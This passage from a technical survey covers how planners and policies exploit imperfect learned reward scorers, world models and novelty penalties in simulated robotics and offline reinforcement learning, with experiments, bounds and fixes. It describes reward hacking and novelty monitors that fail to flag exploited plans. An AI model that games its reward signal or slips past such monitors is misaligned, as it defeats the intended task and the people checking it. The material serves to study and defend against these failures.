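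More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 program labels, hard search became safe on the drawer, with a return of 948, but on the plate the return fell to 319, lower than with 500 labels. Opening the window was an exception to the whole pattern, because hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels.

Bakshi and Bose also replaced the simulator inside the planner with a learned model of the robot's dynamics. Searching harder against the learned scorer still lowered the return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. The perfect scorer still beat the cloned policy on both.

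### A bound on the true gain

How much of a scored gain is real depends on two quantities, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Consider the $N$ plans at one state, and rescale the weights so that they average 1. A plan with $w_i=3$ then counts three times as much as it would without search. Let $J_i$ be the true return of plan $i$ in the scorer's units, and let $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$ be the scorer's error. The true gain from searching is the weighted average of the true returns minus their plain average:

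$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)J_i.$$

The scored gain $\hat\Delta$ is the same expression with $\hat J_i$ in place of $J_i$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e),$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error. Taking $\bar e$ away changes nothing, because the terms $w_i-1$ sum to zero. An error that all the plans share is therefore harmless. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

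$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta|\le \sigma_e\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the plans. The quantity under the root is the chi-squared distance between the planner's weights and equal weights, so $s$ measures how far the search has moved the weights and is 0 without search. If the planner divides the weight equally among the best $k$ plans, $s=\sqrt{N/k-1}$, which is about 16 for the single best of 256.

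Suppose the learned returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The top plan of 256 will score about 2.8 above average. But the scored gain may be wrong by $0.5\times16=8$, so the plan's true return could be 5.2 below average. If the planner divides the weight among the best 64 plans, the scored gain is about 1.3 and $s$ is about 1.7, so the true gain is at least 0.4.

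The bound is exact in that some pattern of errors reaches it. For the single best plan, the worst pattern is one large overestimate on that plan and equal errors on all the others, like the one worthless output among 10,000 in the earlier example. Real errors will rarely follow this pattern. Sampling more plans weakens the guarantee because, if scores follow a bell curve, the top score's lead grows only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, while the possible error grows as $\sqrt{N-1}$.

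The same inequality gives a threshold. Applied to the scores themselves, it shows that $\hat\Delta$ is at most $\sigma_{\hat J}\,s$, where $\sigma_{\hat J}$ is the standard deviation of the learned returns across the plans. The guaranteed gain is then

$$\hat\Delta-\sigma_e s\;\le\;(\sigma_{\hat J}-\sigma_e)\,s.$$

If the scorer's errors vary at least as much as its scores, the right-hand side can't be positive, so no choice of weights guarantees a gain. If the errors vary less than the scores, some amount of search always guarantees a gain. Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from weights that rise linearly with the score, $w_i=\max(0,(\hat J_i-c)/\lambda)$, where $c$ is set so that the weights average 1 and the temperature $\lambda$ satisfies $\lambda s=\sigma_e$.

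Pairwise comparisons do not determine the scale of a learned return. If we rescale the true returns to fit the learned ones as closely as possible, the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e=\sigma_{\hat J}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma_{\hat J}$ is the standard deviation of the learned returns and $\rho$ is the correlation between true and learned returns across the plans. A gain is then certifiable exactly when $\rho$ is positive, though the gain may be tiny. At $\rho=0.07$, for example, $\sigma_e$ is 99.8% of $\sigma_{\hat J}$.

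These results apply to choosing among plans at a single state. Over an episode, the robot also loses return because the plans are noisy, because it executes an average of them instead of any one plan, and because each plan extends only 20 steps ahead. The theorem doesn't cover these losses, so Hopper can lose return even with a perfect scorer.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The drawer scorer with 500 program labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but across the planner's own 256 proposals, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. By contrast, the Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 at individual steps of the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. A scorer that read camera images instead of the simulator's state ordered 87% of held-out drawer pairs correctly, but hard search against it opened the drawer in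 one run out of ten.

A likely reason is that the two tests differ in difficulty. The labelled drawer motions ranged from undisturbed to heavily disturbed, so many pairs were easy to rank. The proposals are small variations on one plan, and ranking them requires finer distinctions. The human labels support this explanation, because the labeller could not tell apart 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 runs out of 10, and it did the same when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs the labeller could decide, again in their true order, it never opened the drawer. The planner needed the order of the close pairs, which the reported accuracy excludes because it covers only decided pairs.

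Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a similar gap when training a policy. They rewarded a robot for opening the middle drawer, using a frozen scorer that rates camera images. The scorer separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.850, but its AUC was only 0.539 against failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. These made up about a sixth of all failures, so they barely affected the overall AUC. Training on the scorer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

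Luo and colleagues explain this with the rule that training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. Most failures accomplished little and scored low, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures could replace them. Applying the rule requires only knowing how the untrained policy behaves. On a second task, stacking cubes, they used it to predict which of three arrangements the training would exploit. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of scorers for robot policies, likewise warns that accuracy measured without a search overstates a scorer's value for training.

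Bakshi and Bose distinguish two ways their planner failed, based on how the scorer rated the episodes the robot carried out. On the drawer with program labels, this rating rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the planner had found states the scorer overrates. With human labels, and on the plate, the rating fell along with the true return, so plans that scored well when the planner chose them scored badly once executed. Bakshi and Bose attribute this second failure to the optimiser's curse, in which the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, and a planner that chooses again at every step repeats the error. They offer both explanations as interpretations, not proven mechanisms. If they are right, comparing the planned score with the score of the executed episode would reveal the optimiser's curse but would miss overrated states, which still score well when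 executed.

Unfamiliarity alone does not predict the damage either. On the window task, most of the states the arm visited lay outside the labelled data even without search, yet this was the only arm task in the experiment where the planner reliably beat no search. An anomaly score would probably have raised alarms throughout the task.

### What the fixes achieved

| Method | HalfCheetah | Drawer, program labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, program labels |
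|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, one scorer | 262 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) | 406 (8 of 10) |
| Hard search, straight-line weights on ensemble mean | 485 | 538 (6 of 10) | 219 (0 of 10) | 360 (7 of 10) |
| Search calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) | 959 (50 of 50) |
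| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 852 (10 of 10) | 852 (10 of 10) | 1,051 (10 of 10) |
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |

The brackets give the number of runs in which the arm completed the task. The cautious ensemble consists of five scorers trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. Its score is their average minus their standard deviation. It worked well on the drawer with program labels, where the planner had been reaching states that were scored too high and on which the scorers disagreed. It helped little elsewhere. Scorers trained on the same labels make some of the same mistakes, and their disagreement underestimated the true spread of error by a factor of up to 2.8.

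Calibration measures the scorer's error where the planner will use the score. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and $c$ is the share that the scorer orders the same way. If the returns follow a bell curve, the correlation is $\hat\rho=\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$, so 75% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.71, and 50% implies zero correlation. The planner converts $\hat\rho$ into an error spread and picks the temperature the theorem recommends. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative, the planner doesn't search.

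Bakshi and Bose call this the safest fix they tested, and the arm completed its task in every run. But in all four columns of the table, the robot would have earned more reward by running the cloned policy without the scorer. With human labels, the method gave the same result as no search because it did not search. Hopper is the exception, with 539 against the cloned policy's 502. On the window task, the method missed some of the available gain because it was cautious.

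These calibrations also ranked the pairs by their true returns, which a real robot would not have. When one author ranked the pairs instead, to calibrate a scorer trained on their own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. The other author's rankings led to very little search, and the drawer opened in all 10. A labeller who shares a mistake with the scorer can't detect it. Both authors also called about 70% of the pairs ties, which inflates the agreement on the rest. After a correction for ties, the drawer opened in all 10 runs with the first author's rankings.

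Labelling pairs from the planner's own episodes helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 ordinary drawer pairs, ran the planner against it, and labelled 250 new pairs from those episodes. Under hard search, the return was 834, compared with 504 for a scorer trained on 500 ordinary pairs. With the cautious ensemble it reached 975, which beat the cloned policy and matched the return with 2,000 ordinary labels. They tested this only on the drawer.

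All of these scorers except the camera-image one are small networks, and the tasks are simulated. The human labels came from two people and covered two tasks. Most of the averages are over 10 runs.

### Selecting the best of several actions

Instead of averaging candidate actions, some robot systems sample several from a policy and execute the one that a scorer rates highest, a method called best-of-$N$. Bakshi and Bose tested it using noisy copies of the cloned policy's action as the candidates. Taking one noisy action at each step, with no selection, earned a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. A perfect scorer recovered the cloned policy's full return at any number of candidates. A scorer trained on 500 pairs did worse than one noisy action from 16 candidates upwards, with returns of 530 on the drawer and 375 on the plate, and on the plate it did worse even with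 4. A scorer trained on 2,000 pairs did better than one noisy action at every $N$, so whether even this weaker kind of search helped or hurt depended on how well the scorer ranked the candidates.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a larger policy that takes camera images and written instructions. They scored candidates with a simulator to which they had added known errors, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects. Across 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulator and to 49.8% with an accurate one. The errors reduced the benefit more for safety violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% of episodes with the faulty simulator and to 4.5% with the accurate one.

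Some groups of tasks did get worse. In one, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose that group because it showed the effect, and it contains only 50 episodes per setting, so chance could account for much of the drop. Their count of individual decisions is stronger evidence. They considered a rule that discards any action the scorer predicts to be unsafe and takes the best of the rest. Under position noise, this rule picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more unsafe actions that the scorer predicts to be safe, and no rule based on the scorer's predictions can remove them.

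Choosing randomly among high-scoring candidates, with better-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped moderately. With errors in the arm's simulated strength, the best settings raised the rate of safe completion by four to five percentage points over always choosing the top-scoring candidate. With position noise, the improvement was about one point.

### Denoising error as a penalty on plans

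In the work described so far, the learned reward failed. Planners also exploit learned models of dynamics, which predict the next state from the current state and an action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem of Skalse and colleagues about large sets of policies also holds for dynamics models, so an imperfect one will generally rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. The more hopeful result for finite sets does not hold for dynamics models.

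An early remedy used an anomaly score. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning with a learned model as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder $g$, on the same recorded experience as the dynamics model. It receives a short stretch of states and actions with random noise added, and learns to output the clean version. During planning, it receives each stretch $x_\tau$ of the proposed plan, and the planner maximises

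$$\sum_\tau r(s_\tau,a_\tau)-\alpha\sum_\tau\lVert g(x_\tau)-x_\tau\rVert^2.$$

The first sum is the predicted reward, computed from a known formula. The second is the denoising error, which should be large for unfamiliar stretches, where the dynamics model is likely to be wrong. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much predicted reward the planner will give up to avoid unfamiliar stretches.

The demonstration task was to raise production quickly from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour in a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The dynamics model was trained on about half a million steps of data. Without the penalty, the planner changed the valve settings abruptly, and the reactor soon departed from the predicted course and exceeded its pressure limit. With the penalty, the reactor followed the predicted course and reached the targets in about ten hours, much faster than with the hand-designed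 controllers.

On HalfCheetah, in longer episodes than those of Bakshi and Bose, they compared two kinds of search with and without the penalty. Gradient search follows the slope of the objective through the networks. Without the penalty, it failed completely and drove the simulator into unstable states. With the penalty, its average return was 12,796. The cross-entropy method repeatedly samples plans, keeps the best and samples again around them. Its return was 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it. The standard deviations were about 3,000 over 15 episodes, so the evidence that the penalty helps is much stronger for gradient search than for the cross-entropy method. On a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, the dynamics model was already accurate and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

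The penalty also discouraged exploration. When the robot learned from its own experience with the penalty in place, it improved quickly for about 10 episodes and then plateaued well below the level an unpenalised method reached after 300. Adding random noise to its actions improved the later results, which suggests that lack of exploration was at least part of the cause.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, applied the same idea to planners that predict image features, adding an autoencoder's reconstruction error to the cost of each predicted state. The final distance from the goal fell by 7% for piles of grains, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth. Each figure averages five scenes and uses the best of four penalty weights for that task, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. On the grains, the smallest weight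 gave a worse result than no penalty.

### When the planner exploits the penalty

A penalty network has errors too, and a planner that exploits one network may exploit the other. Boney and colleagues raised this problem themselves but argued that a denoising autoencoder escapes it. For random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible denoiser is

$$g(x)=x+\sigma^2\nabla\log p(x),$$

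where $p$ is the density of the noisy training data. The correction $g(x)-x$ is therefore an arrow that points towards more familiar plans, and a planner that follows it should end up among them.

That argument does not cover the penalty they used. Squaring the length of the arrow discards its direction and leaves $\sigma^4\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert^2$, which is zero wherever the density is flat. Suppose the noisy data form two clusters on a line, centred at −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1. The density at 0 is over 130,000 times lower than at either centre, but the pulls of the two clusters cancel there, so the denoising error is 0. A normal point one standard deviation from its cluster's centre has an error of $\sigma^4$. By this measure, the empty middle is more normal than almost all of the data, and a gradient search that starts close to it will settle there.

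Treating $g(x)$ as a constant when computing the gradient keeps the direction of the arrow, so a search that starts near 0 moves towards one of the clusters. Boney and colleagues tried this and saw no benefit, so they kept the simpler version. The cross-entropy method can't use the arrow because it compares only the sizes of penalties. A follow-up paper, *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019), acknowledges that denoising error is not an accurate penalty for such methods and replaces it with a learned energy function. On HalfCheetah, the return was 13,052 with the energy function and 12,967 with denoising error. That difference is negligible given the spread, so the flaw seems to have done little harm on this task.

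The formula describes an ideal denoiser, but a trained one may behave differently far from its training data, where ordinary autoencoders can reconstruct inputs almost perfectly. A plan that exploited both networks would have a high predicted reward and a low penalty but a bad outcome. The denoising error would be useless for monitoring that plan, because the planner chose it partly for its low error.

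Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show that a score can fail as a monitor even when the planner never optimised it. They ran the cross-entropy method on published models that predict image features, and carried out the current plan after every round of search. In a task that requires passing through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. They then tested whether novelty scores computed from the predicted states could separate failing plans from working ones. The best AUC was 0.56 on this task and 0.63 on a cube-moving task. The planner had searched for plans whose predicted end state resembles the goal, so the predicted end states looked realistic whether or not the plan worked.

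The gains that Jing and Boularias report don't contradict this. As Tian and colleagues point out, a penalty used during the search can help without reliably identifying bad plans. It only has to be somewhat higher for bad plans on average, so that the search moves towards better ones.

The shape of the penalty also matters. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, show that disagreement within an ensemble can have local minima far from any data, where a gradient search for low uncertainty gets stuck. They instead learn the direction towards the data at several noise levels, starting with heavy noise so that the directions are useful from further away. They prove that following the exact directions leads to the data, but the proof does not cover directions learned by a network. Lee (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, trains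 a network to predict which plans are infeasible and adds a further penalty to keep that network's errors from misleading the planner.

Tian and colleagues penalise plans whose predicted states are inconsistent with the commanded movements, rather than plans that are unfamiliar. A small network estimates the total movement commanded between each pair of successive predicted states. The penalty is the squared difference between this estimate and the movement in the plan. On the door task, the penalty raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, compared with 61% for a penalty on disagreement among five models. It worked because the planner had been exploiting a specific mistake. The recorded positions in the training data moved half as far as the images showed, and the model had learned both rates. Retraining on corrected positions, without the penalty, gave a success rate of 82%.

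The consistency penalty also became less effective with longer search. With 60 rounds instead of 30, success fell from 76% to 65% on the door task but did not fall on the cube task. One would expect this drop if the planner had begun to find plans that satisfied the dynamics model and the penalty but still failed.

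## Novelty scores as penalties when learning from logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed log. Unlike a robot that replans at every step, it can't try an action and see the result while it learns. Researchers use this method where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in medicine or driving. The log is a list of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, each giving a state, the action someone took there, the reward, and the state that followed.

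### How the penalty enters training

Many methods train a value network $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The reward comes from the log, but the maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including actions that are not in the log. The network has to extrapolate values for those, and the maximum favours the ones it overrates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary training corrects such errors, because the policy tries the overrated action and receives a lower reward than predicted. With a fixed log, the policy can't try the action, so the estimate stays too high.

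The errors also build up. Suppose every action has a true value of 0, and each state has ten unlogged actions whose estimates equal that of the logged action plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten errors averages about 1.5. If $\gamma=0.99$, the error $e$ in the logged actions' values settles at about 150, the solution to $e=0.99(e+1.5)$.

Anti-exploration methods subtract a novelty score $b(s,a)$ to keep the policy near the log. The obvious place to subtract it is the reward, because exploration methods add their bonuses there. But every reward in the log belongs to a logged action, for which $b$ is close to 0, so this would change almost nothing. Rezaeifar and colleagues instead subtract it where unlogged actions enter the calculation. The target for the value network becomes

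$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')-\alpha\,b(s',a')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy, with weights $\theta$, is trained on the logged states to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))-\alpha\,b(s,\pi_\theta(s))\big].$$

With exact values for every state and action, subtracting $b$ from the reward would produce the same policies, since replacing $Q$ with $Q+b$ turns one update into the other (with $\alpha=1$). The equivalence fails when the value network trains only on logged pairs.

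The two updates use different properties of the score. The value update uses the level of $b$ at the action the policy chooses. The policy update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s)\,\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\alpha\nabla_a b(s,a)\big],$$

which depends only on the slope of $b$. A score can be low for logged actions and high for all others, yet have a slope that leads the policy nowhere.

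Rezaeifar and colleagues also relate their method to the more common approach of keeping a policy close to the one that produced the log. They define a reference policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta b(s,a)/\tau}$, and penalise the learned policy for diverging from it. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, this becomes the anti-exploration method. The reference policy then always chooses the action with the lowest score, so the method pulls the learned policy towards that action even if it is bad.

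### The case against random network distillation

Rezaeifar and colleagues tried random network distillation (RND) as $b$, with its predictor trained on the logged pairs. They got poor results and concluded that RND could not tell logged actions from others.

Their evidence came from logs of simulated robots, including a two-legged walker controlled by a mediocre policy. They kept the logged states but replaced the actions with random ones, with actions shuffled from elsewhere in the log, or with noisy copies of the originals. The RND scores of the altered state-action pairs largely overlapped with those of the logged pairs. The researchers suggested that RND might suit images better, since random convolutional networks are known to extract meaningful image features.

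They replaced it with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which compresses the state and action together but rebuilds only the action, with the state as an extra input to the decoder. Its reconstruction error therefore measures how unusual the action is for that state. The code is a random sample, and training penalises codes that carry too much information, which limits how well the network can copy any action it is given. The code's size would not prevent copying, because the code has 12 numbers and an action has only 3 or 6 for the walking and running robots. In the same test, the CVAE gave most altered actions higher scores than logged ones, and the scores rose with the amount of noise.

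On D4RL, a standard collection of logs for offline learning, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. On 12 walking and running datasets, the CVAE method averaged 50.3, compared with 25.0 for imitating the log and 52.3 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which directly lowers the values of unlogged actions. On 12 datasets for a simulated hand, the CVAE method averaged 42.6 and CQL 40.3. That lead is weak evidence, because the CVAE method scored about 0 on half of the hand datasets and had standard deviations above 20 points on several of the others.

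The benchmark table has no entry for RND, so the case against it rests mainly on the overlapping scores.

### A score that detects but is hard to minimise

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the detection test on the same walker dataset and got the opposite result. RND separated logged actions from random and noisy ones about as well as the disagreement among 25 trained value networks did. They found that the predictor in the earlier project's published code had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor that is too small can't match the target even on logged pairs, so its error is high everywhere. But the settings used for the earlier paper were not listed, so they could not confirm that this caused the difference.

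Theory also suggests that RND detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks with the same architecture, half the RND error has the same distribution as the variance among separately trained networks. With $K$ outputs, the error at a given input is its expected value multiplied by $\chi^2_K / K$, where $\chi^2_K$ is a chi-squared variable with $K$ degrees of freedom. With one output, the error falls below a tenth of its expected value 25% of the time. With 32 outputs, the number that Nikulin and colleagues used, the chance is below one in a billion. More outputs therefore remove low scores that occur by chance, but not low scores at inputs where a whole ensemble would agree. The proof does not cover networks of ordinary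 width.

Yet good detection did not produce good policies. When Nikulin and colleagues used RND as the penalty, the policy scored below CQL on the walker and hopper datasets. They suspected that the policy could not find the actions with low penalties, and tested this by removing the value network. The policy then had to minimise only

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+b(s,a)\big],$$

where the first term keeps its actions somewhat random. A policy that minimises $b$ successfully should reach about the same scores as the logged actions and move closer to them.

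The experiments varied how the random target combined the state with the action. The usual method, concatenation, joins them into one list of inputs. With this method and two others, the penalty on the policy's actions stayed far above the penalty on logged actions, and the distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones sometimes grew during training. The logged actions show that low scores were available, but the policy never reached one, so it can't have been exploiting a low point in the penalty.

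The design that worked was feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. The main part of the network receives the action and computes a list of hidden numbers $h$. Another part receives the state and computes a scale and a shift for each of them:

$$h\;\mapsto\;\gamma(s)\odot h+\beta(s).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are functions of the state, unrelated to the constants above. The state can thus amplify, suppress or reverse each feature of the action. With FiLM in the target, the policy lowered the penalty to about the level of logged actions and learned to imitate the log. In further tests, bilinear layers throughout the target, which multiply state and action features together, worked about as well but used more compute.

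Nikulin and colleagues illustrated what may have changed with a small dataset of four states and two-dimensional actions, in which each state's logged actions lay in a different corner of a square. They plotted the direction in which the penalty falls fastest from each point. With concatenation, the directions were noisy and pointed to the correct corner only from nearby, whereas with FiLM they varied smoothly and pointed to it from everywhere in the square. They offer this explanation only as a hypothesis for larger problems.

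It also suggests that the CVAE's earlier success over RND may be due partly or entirely to the slope of its penalty, rather than to better detection. If the rebuilt action $\hat a$ changes little when $a$ changes, the slope of $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$ is about $2(a-\hat a)$, so reducing the penalty moves the action towards its reconstruction, which is usually a typical action for that state. RND error has no such built-in direction. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that the CVAE penalty fell smoothly during training while the return rose, so their policy could evidently follow the slope.

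### Benchmark results and later versions

The method of Nikulin and colleagues, with FiLM in the target and a bilinear first layer in the predictor, averaged 85.2 on 18 walking and running datasets. This matched the best methods that train many value networks, one of which used up to 500. A million updates took 20 minutes, compared with 13 minutes without the penalty and seven hours with 500 value networks. On six datasets, with FiLM always in the target, changing the predictor's design moved the average from 67.3 for a gated predictor to 99.9 for a bilinear one.

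These scores depended on choosing $\alpha$ separately for each dataset, and the values ranged from 0.1 to 25. Nikulin and colleagues estimate that a user would need to try at least five trained policies in the real environment to get satisfactory results. Such testing is not fully offline, and it would be hard to do with medical patients.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* uses ten random targets instead of one. Each time a pair comes up in training, the predictor learns from a randomly chosen target. Consider a single output. If the ten targets give values with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best prediction $f$ for a pair seen $n$ times is the average of $n$ random draws. The variance of that average is $\sigma^2/n$, so

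$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f^2-\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right]=\frac1n.$$

The network therefore contains a rough count of how often each pair occurred. The penalty in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* combines the square root of this estimate with the squared distance between $f$ and $\mu$. For unlogged actions there are no draws to average, so the predictor extrapolates. If its output happened to equal $\mu$, the penalty would be 0, as if the action had occurred infinitely often.

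Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, show that novelty scores can be low far from the data. They trained ordinary RND on points around a circle, and scores in the empty middle overlapped with those on the circle. A similar error could be serious for a car trained on logs in which drivers steer left or right around a tree but never go straight ahead, because driving into the tree could receive only a small penalty.

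They replace the random target network with cosine waves:

$$f_j(x)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega_j\cdot x+\phi_j).$$

The frequencies $\omega_j$ are random with standard deviation $1/\ell$, and the phases $\phi_j$ are uniform. The target's values at two points a distance $d$ apart then have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, which is 0.61 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.01 at $3\ell$. A smaller $\ell$ makes the target harder to predict in gaps between the data.

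However, in a two-dimensional test, small values of $\ell$ also made the score noisier, while large ones blurred the boundary of the data. Removing low points this way may therefore make the slope harder to follow. Jeong and colleagues suggest trying a half, a third and a fifth of the median distance between logged points for $\ell$. On all 17 datasets they checked, one of these performed about as well as the best value from a wider search.

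| Method | Walking and running, 18 datasets | Mazes, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm without a penalty | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| RND with FiLM, original report (4 seeds) | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| RND with FiLM, later runs (10 seeds) | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| Ten random targets (10 seeds) | 86.0 | 76.0 |
| Cosine target (10 seeds) | 87.8 | 76.6 |

These scores cannot be compared with the earlier CVAE results, which covered a different set of datasets. The difference between the two RND rows for mazes may be partly due to a newer version of the maze data. Results also varied widely between seeds. On one maze dataset, RND averaged 38.5 in the later runs with a standard deviation of 29.4, while the version with ten targets averaged 86.2 with a standard deviation of 5.4. This would be expected if a single random target sometimes has a bad slope or a harmful low point, but other randomness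 in training could also cause it.

We can't tell from the benchmark which problem the newer versions solved. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* kept FiLM and the bilinear layer, so its gains are little evidence of whether extra targets alone would fix the slope. Jeong and colleagues chose the penalty's strength and $\ell$ for each dataset from 15 combinations, which could explain some of their two-point lead.

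### Telling an exploitable score from an unoptimisable one

A learned penalty can fail because the policy finds a bad action with a low score, or because the slope never leads it to the good actions. Both failures are compatible with excellent detection. Suppose an action is one number between −1 and 1, the logged actions are all very close to 0, and the policy starts at 0.5. Consider two scores:

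$$b_1(a)=1-e^{-a^2/0.005},\qquad b_2(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } 0.29<a<0.31\\ a^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both $b_1$ and $b_2$ separate logged actions from random ones almost perfectly, and the hole in $b_2$ contains only 1% of random actions. At 0.5 the slope of $b_1$ is about $4\times10^{-20}$, so the policy stays where it is, with a score of almost exactly 1. The smooth slope of $b_2$ makes it easy to minimise, but a policy taking small steps follows this slope down into the hole and stops near 0.3, with a perfect score of 0.

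An experimenter can tell these failures apart by freezing the scorer, training a policy on its scores alone, and comparing two measurements with their values for held-out logged actions.

| Final score | Distance from logged actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | The penalty works in this test |
| Low | Large | The policy has found an exploitable low point |
| High | Large | The policy can't follow the slope |

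The comparison should use held-out actions because the scorer may have memorised the ones it trained on. The experimenter should also check low-scoring actions far from the log, either in a simulator or with an independent score, because some unlogged actions are good.

A search that doesn't use the slope can confirm the diagnosis. For each logged state, the experimenter samples thousands of actions and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the kept actions are close to the logged ones but the trained policy's actions are not, the slope is the problem. If some of the kept actions are bad and far from the log, the score has exploitable low regions. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because in a six-dimensional action space, a low region that spans 1% of each dimension fills only one part in a trillion of the space. A policy following the slope might still reach it.

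The experimenter should then repeat the training with the value network included. Nikulin and colleagues tested without one, so only the randomness term pulled the policy away from the log. A value network that overrates some unlogged actions pulls the policy towards them, and could lead it to low points it would otherwise never reach. The good benchmark scores with FiLM suggest this was not a serious problem on those datasets.

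The diagnosis also affects how else the score can be used. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes compressing state-action pairs into discrete codes and basing a penalty on their counts. A raw count is constant within the region each code covers, so it has no gradient there, but it can still lower the value target or filter out unfamiliar actions proposed by an imitation policy.

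## Models of expert behaviour as rewards for robots

Anti-exploration methods add a penalty for straying from recorded data to a task reward, whereas imitation methods use closeness to the data as the reward itself. A designer who can't easily write a reward for walking can record an expert, train a model on the recordings, and reward a policy for behaviour that gets a high score from the model. The true objective is to do what the expert was doing, including achieving whatever the expert was trying to achieve.

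### Video likelihood as a reward

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called VIPER that needs only videos of the expert, with no record of the expert's actions. A compression network turns each frame into a grid of 64 or 256 codes, and a transformer learns to predict each code from the ones before it. Adding up the log-probabilities of a frame's codes gives the log-likelihood of the frame. The transformer is then frozen, and the policy's reward at step $t$ is

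$$r_t=\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$ and $k$ sets how many earlier frames the model receives.

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the whole video, so maximising them means producing the single most probable video. That video may not resemble anything the expert does, just as the densest point of a high-dimensional Gaussian is unlike its samples. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur.

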